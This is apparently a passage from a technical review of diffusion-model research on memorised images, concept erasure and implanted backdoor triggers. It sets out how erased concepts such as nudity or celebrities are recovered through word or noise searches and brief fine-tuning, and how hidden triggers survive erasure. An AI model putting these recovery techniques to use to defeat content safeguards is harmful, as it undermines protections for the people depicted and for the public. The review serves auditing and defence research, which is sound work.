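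A median of four neurons remained for verbatim captions and 21 for template ones. A single neuron was enough for 28 captions. Two neurons, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim captions. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the median similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09 for verbatim captions, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 0.80. Even switching off 750 neurons didn't noticeably reduce general picture quality.

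Template memorisation was often less compact, and about a third of those captions involved 50 neurons or more.

### Whether the picture itself has a location

All five NeMo researchers later worked on *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), which challenges the idea that a picture is stored in a particular location. They tested whether the picture was really gone from models after NeMo or another method, Wanda, had removed the weights that seemed responsible. They searched directly among the vectors that a text encoder could pass to the U-Net, including many that no real prompt would produce, instead of trying more captions.

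The table gives the share of memorised pictures that each model still reproduced in at least one of ten attempts.

| Treatment | v1.4, original caption | v1.4, after the search | v2.0, original caption | v2.0, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – | 100% | – |
| NeMo | 20% | 99% | 6% | 100% |
| Wanda | 0% | 72% | 0% | 53% |
| Fine-tuning the whole U-Net | – | 2% | – | 6% |

A long enough search can make the model produce almost any picture, so producing one does not prove that the model memorised it. The researchers therefore ran the same search for pictures the model had not memorised, and recovered at most 2% of them. Reproducing these pictures reliably took at least ten times as much searching.

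They then looked for a common location among different vectors that reproduced the same picture. They started the search from 100 scattered points, and all 100 led to vectors that reproduced the picture but were no closer together than the starting points. Activity inside the U-Net varied about as much across these vectors as across captions of different memorised pictures. Finally, they applied NeMo and Wanda to the vectors and compared the weights each method selected for pairs of vectors for the same picture. The overlap was below 60% in most layers for Wanda and mostly above 80% for NeMo. The NeMo figure is inflated because the researchers counted a layer as full agreement if NeMo selected nothing in it. In the first layer, where NeMo found most of its neurons, the overlap was about 60%.

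Fine-tuning every weight in the U-Net was far more effective than removing a few, whereas fine-tuning with a LoRA failed.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. NeMo identifies neurons that a caption needs to trigger a memorised picture. Hintersdorf and colleagues themselves write that other parts of the U-Net, such as the convolutional layers, then carry out the copying. If so, switching off the neurons stops the caption from triggering the picture but leaves the picture in the model, which is what the later search found. "Locating" a memorised picture can mean finding what lets the caption trigger it or finding where it is stored, and only the trigger seems to be confined to a few neurons.

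The evidence against locality also has limits. Most of it comes from artificial vectors, which could reach the picture by routes that no caption uses. The varied activity was measured only at the first denoising step, so the routes may converge later. Closing the caption's route could be a reasonable repair if the concern is ordinary users, but not if it is someone who has the weights and a motive to recover the picture.

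Nobody yet knows whether newer models behave the same way. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tried the standard list of 500 captions on Stable Diffusion 3, and only 39 produced a picture even moderately similar to the training image. The list came from older models, so Stable Diffusion 3 may have memorised other pictures that nobody has catalogued.

### Tracing an implanted link

A limited search of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that applies causal tracing to an implanted trigger in an image model. Some papers use similar terms for a different task. For example, Wang and colleagues call one part of T2IShield "backdoor localization", but it locates the trigger word in a prompt, not the implanted association in the weights.

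Every method in this section requires knowledge that an auditor may lack. Causal tracing needs a prompt that produces the concept, the word to damage, and a description of the target for CLIP to score. LocoGen and the method from Zarei and colleagues also need a neutral replacement. An auditor can supply all of this only after working out the trigger and target.

An auditor with one suspicious prompt could make some progress by damaging its words one at a time until the kingfisher disappears, then restoring each of the 70 U-Net layers for that word. This takes a few hundred images even with several random starts, which is practical for one prompt but not for every token in the vocabulary.

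NeMo requires less than the other methods because it can be used without knowing what the image shows. It needs only a caption that triggers the image and a model that tends to produce the same image from different starting noise. An implant with one fixed image as its target should meet the second condition, but the link from "beautiful cat" to a zebra might not, because the zebras can vary between images.

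Tracing can also mislead an auditor who is looking for an implanted link. If the link is in the text encoder, the unaltered U-Net draws the kingfisher normally, and restoring one of the U-Net's convolutional blocks after the researcher damages the word could well bring the bird back. The trace would then point to the U-Net, which nobody changed. Tracing finds the states that carry information about the kingfisher, but an auditor who wants to repair the model needs to find the weights that created the link.

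Researchers could measure how often causal tracing locates the right component by running it on one model with an altered text encoder and another with altered cross-attention matrices.

An auditor who has a clean reference model can find the component without tracing, by putting the clean text encoder into the suspect model and repeating the triggering prompt. If the kingfisher disappears, the link depends on changes to the text encoder. If it still appears, changes elsewhere are enough to produce the link.

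## Concept erasure and the recovery of erased concepts

Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it no longer produces a named concept, such as an artist's style or a type of object. Diff-QuickFix, the edit from the last section, is one example, though the prompt "Starry Night painting" could still produce Van Gogh's style after the edit. Several teams have since looked for erased concepts more systematically, by searching for other inputs that bring them back or by briefly retraining the model. Their results help show what erasure changes inside a model.

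Developers want erasure mainly for models that anyone can download. The first Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, but users could switch it off. Retraining on filtered pictures takes a lot of computing and is only partly effective. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that it took 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0. When they ran the same 4,703 prompts through two versions of the model, version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts and version 2.0 still produced 417.

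### Training a model away from its own prediction

Their own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept and no pictures. It relies on a standard technique called classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step, the network makes one noise prediction with the prompt c and another with an empty prompt. The software then exaggerates the difference between them:

guided prediction = ε(x_t, t) + α[ε(x_t, c, t) − ε(x_t, t)]

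Here x_t is the noisy image at noise level t, and α is a number greater than 1. If the predictions were single numbers, 2 for the empty prompt and 5 for "Van Gogh", then with α = 3 the guided prediction would be 2 + 3 × (5 − 2) = 11. Without guidance it would be 5, so guidance strengthens the prompt's effect on the picture.

ESD reverses this difference. It makes a copy of the model and trains the copy to predict

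ε_θ(x_t, c, t) ← ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η[ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t)]

where θ* stands for the original weights, which stay frozen, θ for the weights in training, and η for the strength of the erasure. In the example, η = 1 gives a target of 2 − 3 = −1. If the prediction for the empty prompt stays at 2, the guided prediction becomes 2 + 3 × (−3) = −7. The original moved the prediction up by 9 for "Van Gogh", and the new model moves it down by 9.

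Training takes 1,000 steps. In each step, the copy partly denoises an image from a prompt that names the concept. The frozen original then makes its two predictions for that image. ESD combines them into the target and changes the copy's weights slightly to bring its prediction closer to that target. All the information about what to avoid therefore comes from what the original model learned about Van Gogh.

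The effect depends on which weights ESD trains. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and hardly affects other artists. ESD-u changes the rest of the U-Net instead and also removes aspects of Van Gogh's style from pictures in other styles. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity, which a model may produce even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

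They also wrote that users could not circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights. The training target gives some reason to doubt this, because it only specifies how the model should respond to the chosen prompt, not to other inputs that might lead to the same picture.

### Remapping a word in the attention matrices

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, a method that erases concepts without training. UCE directly calculates new key and value matrices for the cross-attention layers. To erase an artist's style, it calculates matrices that map the artist's name to the output the original matrices gave for a more general word, such as "art".

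The user lists some concepts to erase (E) and others to preserve (P). Let W_old be one of the original matrices, cᵢ the text vector of a concept to erase, and vᵢ* its new output, which is W_old times the vector for "art". UCE finds the matrix W that minimises

Σ_E ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum is small when the erased concepts get their new outputs, and the second is small when the preserved concepts keep their old ones. Diff-QuickFix minimised a similar expression, but its second term discouraged changes to the matrix in general, whereas UCE can protect particular words.

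Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

W(Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ) = Σ_E vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ

and multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket gives the solution:

W = (Σ_E vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors together span the whole space, so UCE can add some standard directions to the preserved list. The edit takes less than a minute.

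Suppose, for example, that text vectors have two entries and that the old matrix leaves every vector unchanged. "Van Gogh" is (1, 0), "Monet" is (0, 1) and "art" is (0.5, 0.5). The edit should give "Van Gogh" the output for "art" and keep the output for "Monet" the same. The second bracket is then the identity matrix, so W equals the first bracket, which has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1).

| Word | Text vector | Old output | New output |
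|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (erased) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Monet (preserved) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Gauguin (on neither list) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.4, 1) |

The edit works exactly as intended for the two listed words, but it also changes the output for "Gauguin", whose vector is partly aligned with Van Gogh's. Adding "Gauguin" to the preserved list would reduce this side effect, though W would then be a compromise between three requirements.

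The side effects grow with the number of edits. In one test, the researchers erased some of 1,000 artists, preserved the rest, and then generated pictures from ordinary photo captions.

| Artists erased | Match between caption and picture (CLIP) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 31.5 | 15.6 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 15.1 |
| 500 | 21.1 | 72.4 |
| 1,000 | 16.8 | 85.5 |

Erasing 100 artists did little damage to the model, but erasing 500 damaged it badly. Some of that damage may come from preserving fewer artists, since the numbers of erased and preserved artists always added up to 1,000.

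### Searching for another word

A model that no longer draws a church on request may have lost the ability to draw churches, or only the connection between the word and that ability. The small example shows how a model could lose only the connection. After the edit, "Van Gogh" no longer gives the output (1, 0), but the vector (2, −1) does. UCE leaves the rest of the U-Net unchanged, so it could presumably still turn that output into Van Gogh's style. If the edit had instead given "Van Gogh" exactly the same output as "Monet", no vector would give (1, 0), and this method of recovery would fail. Each edit therefore needs testing to find out whether the model can still produce the erased concept.

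Pham, Marshall and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4 in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). For each erased concept, they used a few example pictures to search for the vector of a made-up word that would make the model draw the concept again. They kept the model's weights fixed because fine-tuning on enough pictures would trivially bring a concept back.

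The main test covered ten objects, including a church, a golf ball and a tench (a fish). The researchers generated 500 images of each and ran a ResNet50 classifier on them. The classifier recognised the object in 77.9% of the unedited model's images.

| Method | Prompt naming the object | Prompt with the new word |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% |
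| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative Prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Average | 9.9% | 57.9% |

Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion steer the model during generation without changing its weights, so the concepts unsurprisingly survived. The other five methods do change the weights, but most of the erased objects could still be recovered.

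The results were similar for other concepts. The recognition rate for two erased film stars, Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, rose from 8% to 67%. For erased art styles, 50 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture matched the artist's real works. The average rose from 1.3 with the artist's name to 3.7 with the new word.

Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods mostly perform "input filtering", blocking the concept's name and similar prompts but leaving the concept in the model. To check whether the search itself had taught the model the concept from the example pictures, they ran the same search for concepts that were probably missing from Stable Diffusion's training data. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of one model's training data. In both cases, the search worked much worse for concepts that the model had not learned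 well. The new words also worked in the original, unedited model, which would be expected if the search had found another way to prompt a concept that both models contain.

The paper's claim that all seven methods were fully circumvented is too strong. After erasure with Forget-Me-Not, the search recovered no churches or English springer spaniels, and chain saws in only 0.2% of images. The method may have removed these concepts, or the search may have missed the right vector. The averages hide this variation, which matters to anyone interested in a particular concept.

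### Searching for the starting noise

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) examined whether Stable Diffusion v1.4 could still produce a concept from suitable starting noise after that concept had been erased. They tested nine erasure methods on up to six concepts each.

They took a real picture of the erased concept with its caption, ran the denoising process backwards to estimate the noise the picture could have come from, and then ran the erased model forwards from that noise. They reasoned that a model that had lost the concept should either fail to rebuild the picture or rebuild it only from very unusual noise.

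To score the pictures, they used PSNR, a measure of how closely two images agree pixel by pixel, and counted 25 decibels or more as high quality. To score the noise, they calculated how probable it was under the normal distribution from which Stable Diffusion draws its starting noise. They did the same for a reference set of unrelated photographs and calculated

relative distance = D(erased concept, random noise) / D(reference photographs, random noise)

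where D measures how far apart two sets of probability scores are. A value near 1 means that churches, for example, need noise no stranger than other subjects do. A high value would suggest that the erasure had made churches unlikely.

| Concept | PSNR, erased with ESD | PSNR, unedited | Relative distance, erased with ESD | Relative distance, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 28.8 | 28.7 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
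| Parachute | 32.5 | 32.5 | 2.43 | 2.17 |
| Tench | 31.4 | 31.4 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Van Gogh's style | 27.3 | 27.6 | 1.77 | 1.76 |

By these measures, erasing a concept made almost no difference. The researchers also found ten clearly different noise patterns for each of several pictures, and concluded that completely erasing a concept may be impractical.

This evidence is weaker than that from the word search. The starting noise contains 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture, so most of the information about the church could come from the noise and little from the model. The test may mainly measure how well a model can rebuild any picture from tailor-made noise, which would explain the close match with the unedited model.

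To check this possibility, the researchers cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and ran the same test on the result. The erased model needed noise that was less probable for the scrambled picture and rebuilt it poorly, with a PSNR of 15. After they put the patches of the rebuilt picture back in order, its CLIP similarity to "church" was only 10% lower than the original's, but a classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. The test therefore responds to what is in a picture, but it is hard to say how much. A model that had never been trained on pictures of churches would make a better comparison. The search for memorised pictures in the last section included a control of this kind.

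### Brief retraining

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, changed the weights instead of the inputs. They briefly fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 from which ESD or UCE had erased objects. They used either a form of ESD with its guidance reversed to strengthen the concept, or DreamBooth, a personalisation method. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the object, averaged over the same kinds of object that Pham and colleagues used.

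| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

In a timed test with cassette players, both kinds of retraining took less than seven minutes on one graphics card. The researchers concluded that the concepts had been dormant. *LURE*, by Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), likewise reports that fine-tuning on three pictures per concept restores objects, characters and celebrities after three kinds of erasure, including UCE.

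We would expect quick recovery if the erased model still held the knowledge, but quick recovery doesn't prove that it did. People use DreamBooth to teach a model subjects it has never seen. To show that a concept was dormant, researchers would have to compare how quickly the erased model learns it with how quickly a model that never knew it does. Liu and Zhang do not report this comparison. It is also unclear whether their reversed ESD took its training signal from the erased model or from the original. If the signal came from the original, that model could have taught the erased model the concept again.

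The results for art styles are even harder to interpret. After DreamBooth, the CLIP similarity for Caravaggio's style reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 in the original model. A score of 0.97 is implausibly high for a match between a picture and a text description.

However, the distinction may matter little to someone deciding whether to release a model's weights. If a few minutes of training bring a concept back, the erasure won't stop a determined user, whether the concept was still in the weights or the model learned it again.

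### Blocking a concept and removing it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) describes two ways erasure could work. In "guidance-based avoidance", the model avoids the concept when prompted for it but keeps the underlying knowledge. In "destruction-based removal", the model becomes much less likely to produce the concept from any input.

They compared seven versions of erasure on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using ten objects and three art styles. Besides ESD and UCE, they included four methods:

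- RECE repeats a closed-form edit like UCE's, each time removing vectors that would still bring the concept back.
- Task Vector first trains a model to produce more of the concept, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.
- STEREO searches for prompts that recover the concept and trains the model to resist them.
- Gradient ascent directly trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely.

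One of their tests repeated the search for a new word. In another, the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model completed the picture. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier found the erased concept. The last column shows how often the classifier found the requested content when the prompt was unrelated to that concept, so higher is better.

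| Method | Prompt naming the concept | New word | Unfinished picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

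Concepts erased with UCE and ESD-x, which change only the layers where the text enters the U-Net, were the easiest to recover with a new word. ESD-u changes the other layers and made recovery noticeably harder, so describing every method as an input filter is too simple.

The methods that best resisted the word search also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised those concepts in about 52–53% of images after STEREO or gradient ascent, compared with 70–75% after ESD or UCE. This makes their low recovery scores harder to interpret, because a model that draws everything less reliably will also draw churches less reliably. But general damage can't explain the whole effect, because gradient ascent cut the recovery score with a new word to 0.6%, while the score on unrelated concepts was still 52.2%.

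An erasure method can pass one test and fail another. STEREO resisted the word search, but the model still completed a fifth of the unfinished pictures with the erased concept. Task Vector did well on both tests in the table, yet when the researchers covered part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, the model still filled the gap with a recognisable version. Adding extra noise during generation brought back a church in some cases where searching for words or prompts had failed, even in models erased with STEREO and gradient ascent. On average, it recovered the concept in only 1–3% of images for those two methods, compared with 22–31% for ESD and UCE. The researchers tried several noise levels and kept the picture that best matched the concept, which raises these percentages.

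The images a model produces in place of an erased concept offer another clue. With stronger gradient ascent or Task Vector erasure, the images tended to settle on a single subject similar to the erased concept, as if the model were still being guided towards the concept but produced its nearest neighbour. With ESD, the replacements were more varied, like images generated without a prompt. Lu and colleagues interpret this as support for their two categories, though they acknowledge that a model that merely avoids a concept could also settle on a single substitute.

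These comparisons date from 2025, and later methods may offer a better trade-off. Damage to other concepts remains a concern, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give it as one reason for proposing a new closed-form edit in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*. ESD and UCE are still used as baselines, for example in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026). Other work addresses flow-matching models, a family that includes Stable Diffusion 3. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure in these models as reward optimisation, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) includes a version of ESD's training loss adapted to them. The recovery results above all come from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and may not carry over. To show that a newer method removes a concept without too much damage to others, researchers would need to report several kinds of recovery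 test together with the accuracy on unrelated concepts.

### Checking a model after erasure

An auditor learns very little from typing the name of an erased concept and getting a picture without it. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, ESD-u and gradient ascent did almost equally well on that test but very differently when the researchers searched for a new word that would bring the concept back. The result can also depend on the sampler. Models edited with ESD or UCE produced the erased concept close to 0% of the time with the usual sampler, which adds no noise during generation, but 13–21% of the time with two standard samplers that do add noise.

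As with memorised pictures, blocking the obvious route may be enough when a company runs the model on its own servers and checks the outputs, but not when anyone can download the model.

Erasure also requires knowing in advance what to erase. ESD needs a prompt for the concept and UCE needs its text vector. The recovery tests have the same limitation, since the searches for words and noise both start from pictures of the concept. None of them would reveal to an auditor that a model has an unexpected link to kingfishers.

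Even after an auditor identifies the kingfisher, erasing it might not remove the link. UCE would change the output for the word "kingfisher", but the prompt "a lantern on a wooden table" doesn't contain that word, and the prompt's vectors might still lead to the bird, much as "Starry Night painting" led to Van Gogh. Researchers have tested this on models with implanted associations.

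## Concept erasure tested on implanted associations

An auditor can try to remove an implanted association by applying concept erasure to either its trigger or its target. In the lantern example, an auditor who knows the trigger can make the model treat "lantern" as a neutral word. One who knows only the target can erase kingfishers and hope that this also removes the link. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on Stable Diffusion v1.4.

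### Editing a known trigger

Wang and colleagues ended their T2IShield study by testing removal on 16 triggers. Eight were look-alike characters whose associations were implanted in the text encoder, and eight were words linked to a fixed picture through a LoRA. The researchers compared two editing methods: UCE, which recalculates the cross-attention matrices, and ReFACT, which edits the text encoder. They gave each method the exact trigger and used the method to make the model treat that trigger like an empty prompt.

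The trigger success rate can make an edit look better than it is. If the edited model draws a grey smear instead of the kingfisher, the rate falls to zero even though the model still doesn't draw the lantern. The researchers therefore also used CLIP to compare each picture from the edited model with a normal picture from the same prompt without the trigger, and averaged the similarity scores over 100 prompts per trigger.

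| Edit | Success rate, text encoder links | Success rate, LoRA links | Similarity, text encoder links | Similarity, LoRA links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 98.5% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| UCE | 0% | 41% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ReFACT | 0% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Over all 16 triggers, ReFACT lowered the success rate from 97% to 1%, and UCE lowered it to 20%. The two methods differ more in their similarity scores. The unedited model scores about 0.5 when it draws the target instead of what the prompt describes. UCE's pictures scored hardly any higher, so even where UCE stopped the target from appearing, it didn't bring the normal picture back.

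Wang and colleagues suggest that most triggers are meaningless tokens, which are easier to represent in the text encoder than in cross-attention. This can't be the full explanation, because three triggers still worked every time after the UCE edit, and two of them were the ordinary words "coffee" and "kitty". All of UCE's failures were among the LoRA links.

ReFACT's success with the LoRA links also needs careful interpretation, because those links are in the U-Net, which ReFACT doesn't change. ReFACT presumably works by changing the text vectors so that the U-Net no longer receives the signal it learned to respond to. If so, the link is still in the LoRA, and a search like the one Pham and colleagues ran on erased concepts might find another word that brings the target back. The removal test didn't include such a search.

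### Longer triggers

In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested the same two edits on four other implants. The table gives the trigger success rate, then the FID for ordinary prompts, which here measures how much the pictures differ from those of a clean reference model.

| Trigger | No edit | ReFACT | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | 100% / 39 | 0.5% / 39 | 0.8% / 129 |
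| "I like this photo." | 100% / 41 | 74.5% / 41 | 0.1% / 47 |
| "beautiful dog" | 47% / 36 | 37% / 37 | 0.6% / 112 |
| New token for a dog toy | 93% / 55 | 82% / 55 | 91% / 73 |

ReFACT removed the single-character trigger but largely failed on the other three, which the researchers attribute to each of those taking up several tokens. However, ReFACT had removed "mignneko" in the T2IShield test, and *Backdoor Sentinel* counts that as a multi-token trigger too. The kind of target may also matter, since "mignneko" replaced the whole picture, while these triggers add a patch or change one object.

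UCE stopped three of the four triggers but badly damaged ordinary pictures in two of those cases. The researchers explain that in the case of "beautiful dog", which the implant had linked to a zebra, the edit maps the phrase to nothing, so the model can't recover the dog. This explains only the bad pictures of dogs. The ordinary prompts in this test didn't mention dogs, so the damage must have spread well beyond the edited phrase.

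### Teaching the model what to draw instead

These results suggest that a repair needs a good replacement for the unwanted picture. In *Sealing The Backdoor*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025) took the replacement from the altered model, since it still produces normal pictures when the trigger is absent. They worked with two implanted associations in the U-Net, one that added a patch to the corner of the picture and one that made the picture black and white.

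In their method, the altered model makes a noise prediction for an ordinary prompt. The same model then receives the prompt with the trigger added, and training moves its new prediction towards the first one. The training also compares the attention maps of the two runs, and minimises

L = (1 − α) L_pred + α L_attn

where L_pred is the average squared difference between the noise predictions, L_attn is the same for the maps, and α sets the balance between them. The trigger has no map in the ordinary run, so the researchers tried several substitutes, including random noise and a blank map.

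People then checked pictures from 100 prompts containing the trigger.

| Method | Patch removed | Black-and-white style removed |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, applied to the trigger | 20% | 59% |
| Matching noise predictions only | 97% | 90% |
| Matching predictions and maps, random noise | 100% | 85% |
| Matching predictions and maps, blank map | 98% | 93% |

ESD trains a model away from its own prediction for a concept, without specifying what the model should draw instead. In the patch test, it blurred the whole picture and usually left the patch in place. Longer training didn't help, as removal fell from 20% after 400 rounds to 13% after 600.

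The researchers also varied α for the patch. With α = 0.5, the method removed the patch from all 50 test pictures. Setting α = 1, so that training used only the maps, removed it from none of them. Correcting the maps was therefore not enough, which fits the earlier evidence that a link can work through the value vectors or other parts of the network.

The auditor may not need the exact trigger. When the trigger was "New Trigger", training with only "New" removed the patch from 99% of pictures, and training with only "Trigger" removed it from 95%. Both figures come from one phrase and one kind of target. An auditor would also want to check that "new" still has its usual effect in ordinary prompts.

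This approach assumes that the trigger adds nothing to the prompt's meaning. An invisible character meets that condition, but "lantern" doesn't. If we delete "lantern" from "a lantern on a wooden table", the altered model draws a bare table, and training on that picture would teach the model to ignore the word.

*Backdoor Sentinel* presents TNC-Detox, a repair method that uses a clean reference model and needs one triggering prompt but not the trigger itself. A language model writes 100 longer prompts that each contain the suspicious prompt word for word. The reference model and the altered model both generate images from these prompts, and a few minutes of training push the altered model towards the reference model's images and away from its own. This lowered the success rates for the four triggers above to between 0 and 4%. After the repair, the FID for ordinary prompts was between 35 and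 47. It got modestly worse for three of the triggers and otherwise stayed close to its earlier value or improved.

The reference model can differ from the suspect model's original. When the researchers repaired altered versions of SDXL, they still used Stable Diffusion v1.4 as the reference, and the success rates fell to between 0 and 5.5%. These results come from the method's developers, who compared it with two editing methods that were not designed for implanted triggers.

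### Erasing a known target

A company may erase a celebrity from a downloaded model without suspecting that the model contains a trigger. In *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) tested whether a link between the trigger and the celebrity would survive the erasure. They implanted links in four ways: through mismatched training pictures, in the text encoder, in the cross-attention matrices, and in layers throughout the U-Net. They then applied six erasure methods, specifying the concept to erase but not the trigger, which was a random string of letters.

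Besides ESD, UCE and RECE, they tested three other methods:

- MACE combines edits to cross-attention with small LoRAs that suppress the concept where it would appear in the picture.
- Receler adds small modules to the U-Net and trains them against prompts that recover the concept.
- AdvUnlearn also trains against such prompts but changes only the text encoder.

The researchers tested ten celebrities and ten everyday object classes, such as birds and ships. The table shows the trigger success rate after erasure, first for celebrities and then for objects. Chance is close to 0% for celebrities and about 10% for objects, because the object classifier has only ten classes.

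| Erasure method | Training pictures | Text encoder | Cross-attention | Whole U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 38% / 84% | 0% / 10% | 69% / 92% | 82% / 94% |
| ESD | 21% / 48% | 0% / 9% | 16% / 38% | 55% / 71% |
| MACE | 44% / 65% | under 10% / 13% | 0% / 74% | 49% / 74% |
| RECE | 80% / 93% | 0% / 12% | 0% / 6% | 80% / 94% |
| Receler | 36% / 39% | 0% / 12% | 0% / 12% | 19% / 35% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% / 28% | 44% / 83% | 8% / 44% | 57% / 62% |

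Before erasure, the four kinds of celebrity link worked in 74–92% of images. Erasure removed most links in the text encoder, but no method fully removed those spread through the U-Net.

Someone who tested the erased models only with the celebrity's name would have missed that the trigger still worked. With the whole-U-Net links, at most 9% of images prompted with the name showed a recognisable celebrity after any of the six methods. After UCE, the figure was 2% for the name and 82% for the trigger.

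Testing the name is also a poor way to tell when erasure is finished. The researchers saved some models partway through erasure and tested them on three celebrities. With Receler, the trigger still worked about half the time after the name had stopped working. Further training weakened the link but also made the model worse at drawing other people.

Receler's low scores come with a similar side effect. Even in a model without an implant, it reduced the recognition rate for other celebrities from 92% to 67%. UCE and AdvUnlearn left that rate almost unchanged.

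### Why the location matters

If the link is in the text encoder, the trigger works like a synonym for the target's name, so editing how later parts of the model process the name's vectors also changes how they process the trigger. But the trigger keeps its own text vector if the link is in the cross-attention matrices, and only the matrix's output matches the target.

Suppose, for simplicity, that text vectors have two entries and "kingfisher" is (1, 0). UCE should change the output for "kingfisher" from (1, 0) to (0, 0) and leave the output for (0, 1) unchanged.

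| Location of the link | Trigger's text vector | Output before UCE | Output after UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cross-attention | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

In the second row, the word "kingfisher" no longer gives the bird's output, but the trigger still does. UCE kept the trigger's link to the bird intact because the auditor had chosen to preserve a vector that happened to be the trigger's.

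RECE searches for vectors that still give the old output, so in this example it would find (0, 1) without anyone naming the trigger. This probably explains why it removed the cross-attention links that UCE left. A link spread through the U-Net doesn't have to reproduce the target's output in cross-attention, because other layers can turn the trigger's signal into the target. RECE's search would then have nothing to find, and 80% of the celebrity images still showed the target.

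AdvUnlearn has the reverse problem. It changes the text vectors for the celebrity's name but leaves the U-Net able to draw the celebrity. An implanted link in the text encoder gives the trigger a separate way to produce the old vectors, and AdvUnlearn's search often missed it. This is the main exception to the rule that erasure removes links in the text encoder.

Braun and colleagues say that links tend to survive when the erasure method changes the same component that contains the link. This holds for UCE with cross-attention links and AdvUnlearn with text encoder links, but not for RECE with cross-attention links. The order of the components and the range of inputs the method searches seem to explain the results better than this match alone.

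Some results fit neither explanation. MACE removed the cross-attention links to celebrities but left most of the links to objects. AdvUnlearn removed nearly all the celebrity links that came from training pictures, although it doesn't touch the U-Net. In another test, the researchers put five links of the same kind in one model, and three of them worked well. MACE reduced their success rates from about 87% to 0.4%, 5% and 30%. Location therefore helps predict whether a link will survive, but an auditor can't rely on it for a particular trigger.

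### Stable Diffusion v2.1 and FLUX.1

The pattern was much the same in Stable Diffusion v2.1, where Braun and colleagues could get only UCE, ESD and RECE to work. Celebrity links implanted in the text encoder survived in at most 1% of images, compared with 71–91% for links implanted throughout the U-Net.

They also ran a smaller test on FLUX.1 [dev], in which they erased the concept of nudity and counted the exposed body parts that a detector found in images from 931 prompts.

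| Erasure method | No implant | Text encoder | Shallow link | Deep link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 275 | 287 | 377 | 761 |
| UCE | 245 | 252 | 354 | 702 |

The deep links again survived best. The figures count body parts, not successful triggers, and one picture can contain several. The prompts also came from a collection of sexual content. Erasure was weaker even without an implant: the same test on Stable Diffusion v1.4 found 197 body parts after ESD and 83 after UCE. The FLUX.1 results are good evidence that the problem isn't limited to U-Nets, but they cover only two erasure methods and one concept.

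### Detecting the links that survive

The links that were spread through the U-Net were easier to detect than to erase. Braun and colleagues ran T2IShield's attention-map test on the celebrity models, and it separated triggering prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC of about 90%.

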